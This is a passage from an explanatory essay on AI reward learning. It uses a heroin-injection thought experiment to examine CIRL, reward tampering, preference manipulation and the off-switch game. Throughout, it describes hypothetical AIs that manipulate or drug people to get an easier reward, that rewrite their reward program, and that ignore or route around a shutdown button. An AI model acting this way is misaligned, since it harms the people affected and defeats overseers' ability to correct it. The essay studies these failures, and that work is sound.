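Economists have the same problem with real addicts. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that addicts could be maximising their lifetime welfare. In their model, past consumption makes people want more, but they foresee this and take it into account. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi replied in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) with a model of smokers who also look ahead but give extra weight to the present whenever they decide, which makes them time-inconsistent. Both kinds of smoker may cut down before an announced price rise takes effect, so evidence of foresight doesn't show that an addict is rational.

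The same purchases can support different taxes, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a pack of cigarettes does $30 worth of later harm to a smoker who will pay up to $8 for it.

| | Rational smoker | Time-inconsistent smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the later harm that counts when buying | 100% | 70% |
| Enjoyment that explains the $8 limit | $38 | $29 |
| True gain from a pack that costs $6 | $2 | −$7 |
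| Tax needed to correct the smoker's own mistake | $0 | $9 |

Nobody observes directly how much smokers enjoy smoking, so each account can fit their behaviour with a different figure for that enjoyment. If every smoker in a country had the same bias, the whole demand curve would fit both accounts. A government has reason to tax cigarettes only for the harm that smokers do to others on Becker and Murphy's account, whereas on Gruber and Kőszegi's the tax should also cover the harm that smokers do to themselves through inconsistency.

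Other behaviour can help decide between the two. A smoker who pays for help with quitting, or asks friends to hide the cigarettes, looks more like someone who expects to make a mistake. But someone who insists that the smoker is rational could attribute the request to a taste for having hidden cigarettes. Most people would reject that explanation as silly, and that judgement is a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong had in mind.

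### Modelling known biases

The most direct remedy is to include known biases in the model of the human. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and time inconsistency. One of its motivating cases is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well without identifying what they value.

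They represent time inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward at delay d by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days about $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

A naive person doesn't foresee this change, while a sophisticated one does. In a small grid world, a naive agent sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent with similar tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The AI has a prior over the agent's tastes, beliefs, strength of discounting, level of random error and type (naive, sophisticated or consistent), and infers them all together using Bayes' rule.

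In one test, the agent ate donuts in two episodes out of three. The AI still gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and this probability rose as the prior probability of large random errors fell. An AI whose model left out time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. Including time inconsistency therefore reversed the conclusion, though a probability of 0.59 indicates only modest confidence.

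Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the two routes. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Their answers show that people find the model's explanations natural, but not that people could have identified the agent's preference from these routes alone, because the participants had already seen episodes suggesting that it preferred the café.

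The method works because its list of possible planners is short. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it has only six, none of them anti-rational, which they don't mean as a criticism, because any method has to assume something. Even within this list, some results leave two explanations open, such as "either the agent is naive or it makes very large random errors".

The method would help with some of the earlier examples, because it can represent a homeowner who approves a house in the false belief that it has no hidden flaws, or a smoker who gives in to a nearby cigarette. The designers would have to add forced injections that override what someone wants to the list, because these are neither false beliefs nor steep discounting. They would also need a prior that didn't favour the compound reward.

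### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases rather than assume them, by training a planner with many adjustable parameters to behave as people do. Mindermann and Armstrong call the work a promising first try and identify two assumptions that make it possible.

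One assumption is that people are close to noisily rational, so training starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational person's behaviour. This rules out an anti-rational planner, because it is too far from the starting point. But it doesn't obviously help in the heroin case. A rational planner with the compound reward already fits the behaviour perfectly, so if the AI can choose that reward, training has no error to correct and may leave the planner unchanged.

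The other assumption is that the AI can learn the planner by supervised learning, which requires examples where the person's reward function is already known. Someone could provide these for games, where the score is public. For addiction, they would have to know what addicts really want before the AI could learn how addicts go wrong. An AI trained on games could apply the planner it learned to addiction only if people made the same kinds of mistake in both.

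Mistakes that disappear as people gain experience may be easier to deal with. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still discovering what they like, such as a new user of a film service. Its results are theorems, which depend on how the person learns, and it includes no experiments.

If the observer knows only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of the reward function. Someone who always takes the same action might get a reward of 1 from it and 0 from every other action, or the same reward from all of them. The observer can still do well by copying the person's latest action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss will be at most 1 greater than the person's.

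A person who keeps making Boltzmann errors reveals more. Suppose their estimates of the rewards converge on the truth, and β is 1. If they end up taking one action 73 per cent of the time and the only alternative 27 per cent of the time, the first is worth about

ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) ≈ 1

more than the second. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this way of reading rewards from frequencies gives a total error that grows roughly as the square root of the number of choices, provided the person's own total error grows no faster. The average error per choice then roughly halves each time the number of choices quadruples. The person's mistakes are useful here because they occur less often when they cost more.

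The theorem requires the observer to know β and the person to converge on the true reward. Both conditions might fail for an addict. If someone took heroin 73 per cent of the time because of a compulsion, the method would still conclude that heroin was worth 1 more to them than the alternative. Many of the simulated users with confirmation bias also failed to converge, and grew more certain of a false belief the longer they played. The theorem also sets the average value of the actions in each situation by convention. Taylor said behaviour couldn't reveal this constant, so even with a perfect result the AI wouldn't know whether the heroin branch was better than the other one.

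### Changing how people are asked

Researchers can try to make people's answers fit the model instead of fitting the model to people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of behaviour and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices.

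In one experiment, participants compared pairs of short routes taken by a delivery vehicle. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. One model assumes that people compare routes by partial return, which is the points collected along the way. Another assumes that they compare routes by regret, which is how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available. The two measures can differ, as they do for a lottery. Winning has a higher partial return than losing, but buying the ticket adds regret in either case.

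Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of pushing people towards one model or the other:

- **Showing the figures.** Some participants saw each route's partial return or regret while choosing. Their choices fitted the intended model significantly better than those of a control group, with about 40 people in each group. An AI couldn't do this in practice, because the figures come from the reward function it is trying to learn.
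- **Training.** With ten people in each group, teaching participants to calculate one of the quantities also had a significant effect for both models. When participants then moved to a new game, the effect persisted for partial return but not for regret, possibly because calculating regret had tired them.
- **Rewording the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, the effects were small, and only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant one.

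Choices that fit the intended model more closely usually produced better reward functions. However, training people to use partial return made their choices fit that model more closely, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed poorly. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question intended to push people towards a third model significantly pushed them towards the regret model instead.

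The rewording experiment is the most relevant to addiction, because it treats a person's answer as depending on the question as well as on what they want. An addict might say that they prefer the drug and also that taking it is a bad decision. Asking about both could separate the craving from the person's own judgement of it, which no record of drug-taking can do. But the AI would still need to assume that the judgement was a better guide than the craving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check their results because they had taught participants the reward function. They also assume that the questions and the training left that function unchanged.

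## Whether the AI can shape the preferences it learns

Most methods for inferring rewards assume that a person's preferences stay the same while the AI learns them. Christiano and Armstrong disagreed about how easily designers can ensure this, and Armstrong later worked with researchers at DeepMind to define exactly what counts as failing to ensure it.

### Rigged and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that learns its reward function while already acting on it. They treat a learning process as a rule that takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations and returns probabilities over reward functions. They define two properties that such a process should have:

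- It is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy makes no difference, on average, to the reward function it ends up with. Otherwise it is riggable.
- It is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns is a fact about its environment. There must be some rule that assigns reward functions to possible environments μ, such that after any history h

P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker reward function pays 10 and the doctor one pays 1. Which properties the process has depends on what the child believes about the parents:

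| The child's belief | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

If the parents agree, their answer is already settled, and asking either one reveals it. If they answer independently, the child expects even odds of each answer whichever parent it asks. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the world settles it. A child who knows the answers in advance picks its career by picking which parent to ask. It would ask the mother even if doing so reduced its reward by 1 under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

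An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but the converse holds only in a limited sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments can be enlarged and given new reward functions. Those reward functions can be odd. In the example with independent parents, the reward function for a child whose parents would both say "banker" is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

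Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's reward is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The delivery robot that makes someone answer at random has the same fault.

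Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on the career example in a small grid, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but got 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking. The learning process treated both careers as equally likely until the agent asked, so the agent took the banker's money and valued this at 4.9, although the true value was −0.1.

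### Why a posterior over a fixed fact passes both tests

A Bayesian agent that treats the person's reward function as fixed can include that function in its description of the environment. The formula for uninfluenceable learning is then the agent's posterior, and conservation of expected evidence also makes the learning process unriggable.

The AI in *Heroin model* also passes. Each possible pattern of behaviour can count as an environment with its own reward function, and forcing heroin on someone reveals part of the pattern without changing it. Taylor's two-model agent fails the first test because it expects that giving a dose will make it more confident that the person likes heroin.

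Both tests rely on the agent's own prior, and they allow any rule that links environments to reward functions. One such rule is that a person wants whatever they would demand after an injection. What they would demand is a fact about them before the AI acts, so an AI that used this terrible rule would be learning in an uninfluenceable way. The definitions exclude an AI that steers its own learning, but they allow one whose designers gave it the wrong thing to learn.

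### Learning in theory and choosing in practice

Armstrong had described this gap in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* (2018). In his version of the game, the AI's first action can manipulate the person, for example by tricking them, drugging them or operating on their brain. The person then follows the best policy for some new reward function, R1, whereas without manipulation they follow the best policy for what they really want, R0. The AI can predict what the person will do in either case.

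No reward function in standard CIRL matches this behaviour, because CIRL rewards depend only on the current state and actions, while the person's behaviour depends on the AI's first action. That action effectively selects R0 or R1, and the AI has a reason to select whichever is easier to satisfy.

Designers could instead let rewards depend on the whole history. Let I be 1 if the AI manipulated the person and 0 if it didn't. Then the compound reward

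Rc = I × R1 + (1 − I) × R0

explains everything the person does. Under this interpretation, the AI chooses nothing about the person's reward function. It merely learns that they had Rc all along, so formally its learning is free of bias.

Armstrong objects that this interpretation is false, since the person knows R0 and not Rc. He adds that the AI still chooses between R0 and R1 in practice, because it will manipulate the person whenever it expects more reward from R1.

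That comparison depends on how the two branches are scaled, which can't be inferred from the person's behaviour. As with the constant that Taylor pointed out, the AI's prior over the equivalent versions determines what happens to the person.

Armstrong suggests using this freedom to rescale the branches until they are about equally valuable, so that the AI has no reason to prefer either. This would remove the AI's incentive to manipulate people, but an AI that is indifferent between drugging someone and leaving them alone could still drug them if doing so saved a little electricity.

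The AI would also have to recognise which rewards are compound, and Armstrong argues that "compound" is not a natural category. He compares it to the philosophical puzzle about "grue", a word for things that are green before some date and blue afterwards. Grue sounds contrived, but someone who started with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define green. Rewards work the same way. Define the mirror image of Rc as

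Rd = I × R0 + (1 − I) × R1

The person's real reward is then

R0 = I × Rd + (1 − I) × Rc

so anyone who takes Rc and Rd as basic will find that R0 is the compound one. A preference for simple rewards might break the tie, but Armstrong isn't confident that it would favour the right one. An AI could describe a person on forced heroin as something that maximises the activation of its opioid receptors, which is a lot simpler than an actual human.

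A post in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning gives an even simpler example. Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, and then switches to another. Pressing X could perform coercive brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants, release the agent from annoying social obligations, or change which button gives it pleasure. The agent's complete program is the same in all three cases.

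One reader of the 2018 post replied that CIRL may not be able to represent manipulation. Both players see the whole state of the world, so the person's state of mind isn't part of it, and designers would need to add a hidden mental state that the AI's actions can change. The model could then represent that a person is drugged, but designers would still have to specify how drugged people behave. Another reader considered the failing minor, because an AI can hardly be expected to work out what people want if they can't do so themselves. Armstrong called it fundamental, and the heroin case supports him, because the person knew what they wanted before the injection.

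### Causal paths to the reward

Another approach is to trace how an AI's actions could raise its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* does this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect an agent's decisions, the state of the world and the agent's rewards. The agent can have a reason to change something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from a decision to a reward, and even then the agent may have no reason to change it.

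In the running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward program wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the program, but the agent can also flip the program's settings itself. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets the program to reward rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The diagram contains a chain from the agent's actions through the program to its reward.

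Tom Everitt and his co-authors examine four designs that cut or restrict this chain. The last column below applies them to heroin, treating what the person asks for as the source of the reward:

| Design | Remaining reason to affect the source of the reward | Heroin case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | To make it pay more | May inject, so that the person asks for something easy to supply |
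| Judges plans by the current reward function and plans for later changes to it | To protect it from change | Abstains, but may stop the person from changing their mind |
| Judges plans by the current reward function and ignores later changes | None | Abstains, but keeps supplying someone who is already addicted |
| Infers the intended reward function directly, as in CIRL | To get better information | Depends on the human model |
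| Uses the reward function the person would have given had the AI followed a fixed, safe policy | To get better information about that reward function | Abstains if the person would have stayed averse |

These results need assumptions like those behind the guarantee for CIRL agents, which real cravings don't fully satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend the last design as a remedy. They compare it to telling an AI to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written. If the AI can learn how people's requests come about, this design also removes the need to specify a human model by hand. However, the AI may ignore a sensible change of mind that the person would not have had without it.

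None of this excludes Armstrong's heroin agent. Its reward function is fixed, and no causal arrow leads from its actions to that function. The injection leaves a person with heroin, which raises the compound reward. A designer can't cut this causal chain, because every useful action also raises the reward through its effects on the world.

### If there is no fixed reward to find

All these remedies except ordinary reinforcement learning's replacement by a current reward function try to recover one reward function that the AI has not distorted, and even that exception protects whichever one is in force. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the view that people's preferences change and that AI systems help to change them. In their model, a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions make up a cognitive state θ, which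 changes along with the state of the world s:

T(next s, next θ | s, θ, action)

Each θ has its own reward function. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he never wants to see them, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist he always wants to see them. He rates the first exposure −100 and each later one 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob would give at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead.

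Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every reward function a person could have and how each action changes which one they have. Better inference therefore can't settle which of these reward functions should count, so someone has to decide.

They compare eight ways of deciding. The heroin case, with invented figures, shows how much these differ. Suppose there are three turns. A dose is worth −1 to someone who isn't addicted and 2 to someone who is, and going without is worth 0 to both. A dose leaves the person addicted on the next turn, and a turn without one ends the addiction.

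| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Person not addicted | Person already addicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Inject | Supply |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Inject | Supply |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Abstain | Supply |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Abstain | Supply one dose, then stop |
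| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves its development unchanged | Abstain | Abstain |
| Myopic | The person's now, ignoring the future | Abstain | Supply |
| Privileged | One that the designers choose, here the judgement of someone not addicted | Abstain | Abstain |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Abstain | Abstain |

Under real-time reward, the injection has a value of −1 + 2 + 2 = 3. Under final reward, it has a value of 6, because the addict at the end judges all three doses. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of language models on human approval comes closest to final reward.

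They place Everitt's work under initial reward. Initial reward protects someone who starts out averse, but locks in the wishes of someone who starts out addicted. It can also lead the AI to change people to suit what they used to want. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If the AI encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it, and the AI goes on encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

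ParetoUD allows a policy only if every possible self considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. This is safe in the heroin case, but it can also block treatment for addiction. Suppose an addiction would not end by itself, and treatment is worth −1 to the addict and 3 to the recovered person. ParetoUD forbids treatment because the addict objects. The constrained objective also forbids it, because treatment changes how the person's preferences develop.

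The privileged objective gives the answers most people would want if the designers pick the right self, but the mathematics doesn't determine which self that is. The same figures could describe a child who dislikes piano lessons until they can play, and many parents would insist on the lessons. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the same structure as Bob's case can make the AI's influence look desirable.

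### Limiting how far an AI may shift preferences

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would recommend doing nothing in most real situations. They regard influence as unavoidable and want to regulate it. In their proposal, the AI maximises an estimate of a person's well-being, subject to constraints on how it may change that person.

The constraint most relevant to heroin is called bounded influence. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, then

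Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Σ over t of Δ(t) ≤ B

Kanwal and Tran leave the limits δ and B to the designers. Suppose that attitudes to heroin run from −2 to 2, δ is 0.5 and B is 10. The AI may not give an injection that moves someone from −1 to 2, because that distance of 3 exceeds δ. Nor can it avoid the limits for long by moving the person slowly. The distance counts again at every step, so even a lasting shift of 0.5 uses up B in 20 steps.

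A separate constraint requires the person to endorse what happened, according to the preferences they end up with. This gives little protection here, since an addict might be glad of the injection. Another constraint limits conflict between a person's short-term wants and their deeper values. It would count against a craving the person is ashamed of, but an AI could also reduce the conflict by weakening those values.

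Bounded influence becomes a problem when the person is already addicted. Treatment that moves them from 2 back to −1 covers the same distance as the injection did, so a limit that blocks the injection also blocks the treatment. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, and they allow other baselines, such as a human tutor in education. A good doctor might serve as the baseline for an addict, but choosing the doctor already assumes that recovery is the right direction, when the constraint was supposed to help decide which changes an AI may cause. Their proposal is a sketch, and no experiments test whether these distances can be measured in real people.

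### Values without a common scale

A more radical objection is that no reward function could describe what a person wants, even at a single moment. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) bases this objection on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the "true utility function" that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. The AI in such a game assumes that the person has a utility function and can be uncertain only about which one.

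One response is to keep several objectives and discard only the options that are worse on all of them. Spizzirri argues that this only postpones the problem, because the AI must still pick one of the remaining options, whether by a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human's decision. Spizzirri also argues that asking for people's preferences about their preferences doesn't help, because those are also values and can conflict in the same way.

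In the heroin case, forcing the drug on someone might score higher on pleasure, and leaving them alone higher on freedom and health. Neither option is worse on everything, so the AI has to ask someone. Asking the person before the injection gives the sensible answer. But the theory doesn't explain why the AI should prefer that answer to the one the same person would give once addicted, and Spizzirri concedes that human judgement on every decision doesn't scale.

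The objection depends on Berlin's view, which Spizzirri defends mainly by citing its influence and giving examples of hard conflicts. Even if some values have no common measure, many choices remain easy. Someone who can't rank liberty against equality in general can be sure that they don't want to be drugged by force. Still, the objection weakens any method that must measure the pleasure of heroin and the worth of a sober life on one scale, as both branches of a compound reward require.

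Spizzirri suggests an AI whose values keep developing through its dealings with people and never become a fixed target, but leaves open whether anyone can build one. This conflicts with the uninfluenceable learning that Armstrong and colleagues want. They warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which means much has to be settled in advance. An AI that remained open to revision could correct a bad rule about what addicts want, but it could also inject someone with an addictive drug and then let that person, now addicted, revise its values.

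## Whether doubt about the reward limits the harm

An AI that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to listen when the person objects, because the objection is evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argued that CIRL therefore gives an AI a natural incentive to accept correction. If this is right, an AI that wrongly favoured injecting someone with heroin would at least stop when they said no.

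### The value of an off switch

In the off-switch game, an AI is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the AI has only probabilities for it. The AI can

- act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the AI off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. Suppose that U is equally likely to be +10 or −10. The first two options are then worth

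acting: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

waiting: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, leaving the switch working and waiting for the person to decide is never worse for the AI than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is because waiting gives the AI free information, which at worst changes nothing.

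The benefit of waiting depends on the person's decision being connected to U. If the switch went off at random, the value of waiting would fall between the values of acting and switching off, so it would never exceed the higher of the two.

The benefit of waiting shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. These figures keep the stakes at 10 either way:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for a rational person | Waiting for a person who errs 20% of the time |
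|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

If a good action would help as much as a bad one would harm, an AI that leans towards acting should wait for the person's decision only if the person's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad. Suppose the person is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If the AI puts the probability that the action is good at 0.70, it has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, so it waits. At 0.90, its chance of being wrong is 10 per cent, so it goes ahead without asking.

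Sometimes an AI should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible. They also prove that an AI with no doubt about the reward has reason to wait for a person's decision only if that person is perfectly rational.

Armstrong's heroin agent is in the bottom row. Once it has learnt how people behave, it is certain of the compound reward, under which forcing heroin on someone is worth 2 and abstaining is worth 1. If it also believes the person is perfectly rational, it expects them to agree and is indifferent between asking and not asking. If asking reduces the reward at all, or if there is any chance that the person will refuse by mistake, the agent does better by injecting them without asking. A refusal couldn't change its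 belief about the reward, because Bayes' rule can't lower a probability that has reached one.

A small doubt about the reward would give the AI a reason to ask first, if it were the right kind of doubt. Taylor had pointed out that the whole heroin branch might be worth 1,000 less than the AI supposes, without any difference in how people behave within it. Suppose the AI gives this a probability of 1 in 2,000. Forcing heroin on someone is then worth 1.5 on average, which is still more than the 1 for abstaining, so an AI that can't ask injects them. If the person can refuse beforehand, the plan is worth almost 2, because they will stop the AI in the one case where the injection would be terrible. Their answer gives the AI a direct comparison of the two branches, which none of their other behaviour does. But the AI gains nothing by asking unless its doubt includes some reward functions under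 which the injection is worse than abstaining.

### When the doubt runs out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the AI's uncertainty about the reward as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) points out that in practice the AI has to learn about the reward from the person's behaviour. This makes the protection that uncertainty provides weaker than it looks.

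Suppose the AI starts with even odds that an action is good and believes that the person errs 20 per cent of the time, both in their earlier choices and at the switch. After one choice suggesting that the action is good, the probability that it is good rises to 0.80. The AI is now as likely to be wrong as the person, so it is indifferent between acting and waiting. After a second such choice, the probability is 0.94. Acting is then worth 8.8 and waiting 7.4, so the AI acts without asking. A single refusal would not outweigh the two earlier choices.

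If the two choices were an addict's cravings, the AI would have lost its reason to ask because of evidence that it misread.

Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched a correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between an AI too certain to accept correction and one too hesitant to be useful.

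Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI in their game has only one source of information, the person's decision at the switch. An AI with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

### Robots that disobey

Milli and colleagues studied whether a robot should obey a person or act on what it has inferred about them. In each round, the person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot obeys or does something else. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from the orders.

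"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that the best robot acts on the posterior mean of the reward weights, and that in expectation it never does worse than a robot that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, as the inferring robot learns the person's preferences, it comes to follow an order only when that order is the best one. Its advantage over the obedient robot is largest when the person is very irrational, though it then takes longer to learn their preferences.

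These results assume that the robot has the right features and the right human model. Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when it doesn't, with ten possible actions per round. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that always obeyed, and its advantage eventually reached the maximum. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than the always-obedient robot.

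A robot might know about taste and price but have no concept of an allergy. If its owner keeps ordering the blander of two dishes because the other contains nuts, the robot can only interpret these orders as mistakes or as odd preferences about taste and price, and it may eventually overrule one of them. An AI whose reward functions counted the pleasure of heroin but not freedom or health would similarly misinterpret refusals of the drug.

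The robot will never follow some orders, whatever it learns. In an example from Milli and colleagues, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights favours the middle action, because either the first or the last is best unless all three tie. If (0, 0) stands for doing nothing, the robot cannot interpret an order to do nothing as correct.

The way the robot estimates the weights also matters. Suppose a robot is 90 per cent sure that its owner prefers tea, but the owner orders coffee. The preferred drink is worth 1 more than the other, and the robot uses the Boltzmann model. With β = 1, the probability that the owner prefers coffee rises only from 10 to 23 per cent, so the robot brings tea. With β = 5, it rises to 94 per cent, so the robot brings coffee. A robot that ignores its prior and picks the weights that make the order most probable (the maximum likelihood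 estimate) brings coffee in both cases.

Milli and colleagues prove that, in their setting, having the wrong β doesn't change the actions of a robot using maximum likelihood, but may change those of the optimal Bayesian robot. If any inferring robot would follow a noisily rational person's first order, so would the maximum likelihood robot.

They use this to detect missing features. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action after seeing only that order. If it wouldn't have done so almost every time, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when none were.

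### A sign error in the reward

The safety results for the off switch and for robots that infer rewards require the AI to have the correct posterior. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer has made a mistake.

In his basic game, an AI chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The risky path is therefore worth 2 or −50. The AI has the correct prior over θ, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its reward function contains a sign error and gives the risky path a value of 2 + 52θ.

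The faulty AI believes that the risky path is worth either 2 or 54. It is unsure about θ and would learn about it from the person, but it prefers the risky path either way. In the off-switch game, the reason to wait came from cases where acting would be harmful. This AI doesn't believe any such case is possible, so its doubt gives it no reason to wait.

The error and θ = 1 occur together 5 per cent of the time, and each time the person loses 50. The best average result they can get is

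0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

The person would be better off without the AI. Carey chose these stakes to make his point, and by the same arithmetic, the game becomes worthwhile once the chance of a sign error is below 1 in 17.

Carey then adds a shutdown button on the risky path. If the AI decides for itself whether to obey, the faulty AI ignores a shutdown order, since it values shutdown at 0. If a fixed rule makes it obey, the person can recommend the safe path and order a shutdown whenever the AI takes the risky one. The person then gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

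The fixed rule works only if the AI can't avoid the button. Carey tried several remedies for this:

| Design | What the faulty AI does when θ = 1 | Can the person gain on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no way round the button | Shuts down when told to | Yes, 0.9 |
| Fixed rule, with a way round the button | Goes round it | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working AI | No, the average is 0 |
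| As above, but shutting down pays what the AI would otherwise have expected, and the detour has a small cost | Shuts down when told to | Yes |
| The same payment, but the detour brings a small gain | Goes round the button | No |

The last two rows are a simple version of utility indifference, a method Armstrong proposed in 2010. Its success here depends on a detail as minor as whether the AI could find another use for the button's parts.

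Carey doesn't dispute the theorems, but he objects that they apply only if the designers have given the AI a correct prior and a family of reward functions that includes the right one. He argues that people need a shutdown button most when the designers have got something wrong. He says that errors in the prior would cause the same trouble, and that problematic discount rates would cause related trouble.

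He also found a gap in the test for missing features. Suppose a robot mistakes a good action and a bad one for the same action, and always performs the bad one. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, so it passes the test and then does harm in every later round. Armstrong's heroin agent could also pass such a test.

Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even when the rest of the system was wrong. The AI also had to have no incentive to remove or bypass it. He thought this was feasible within the CIRL framework but did not show how.

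### How accurate the human model has to be

No human model will ever be perfect, but its errors may be much smaller than a sign error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) therefore asked whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

A small error in an AI's model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the reward it infers. This can happen when the AI infers reward parameters by maximum likelihood from a fixed set of observed actions, and the possible actions form a continuous range. For any such data and any human model, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction is artificial, because the person departs from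 the model at exactly the actions that the AI happened to observe and almost nowhere else.

For less contrived people, they prove a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the human model

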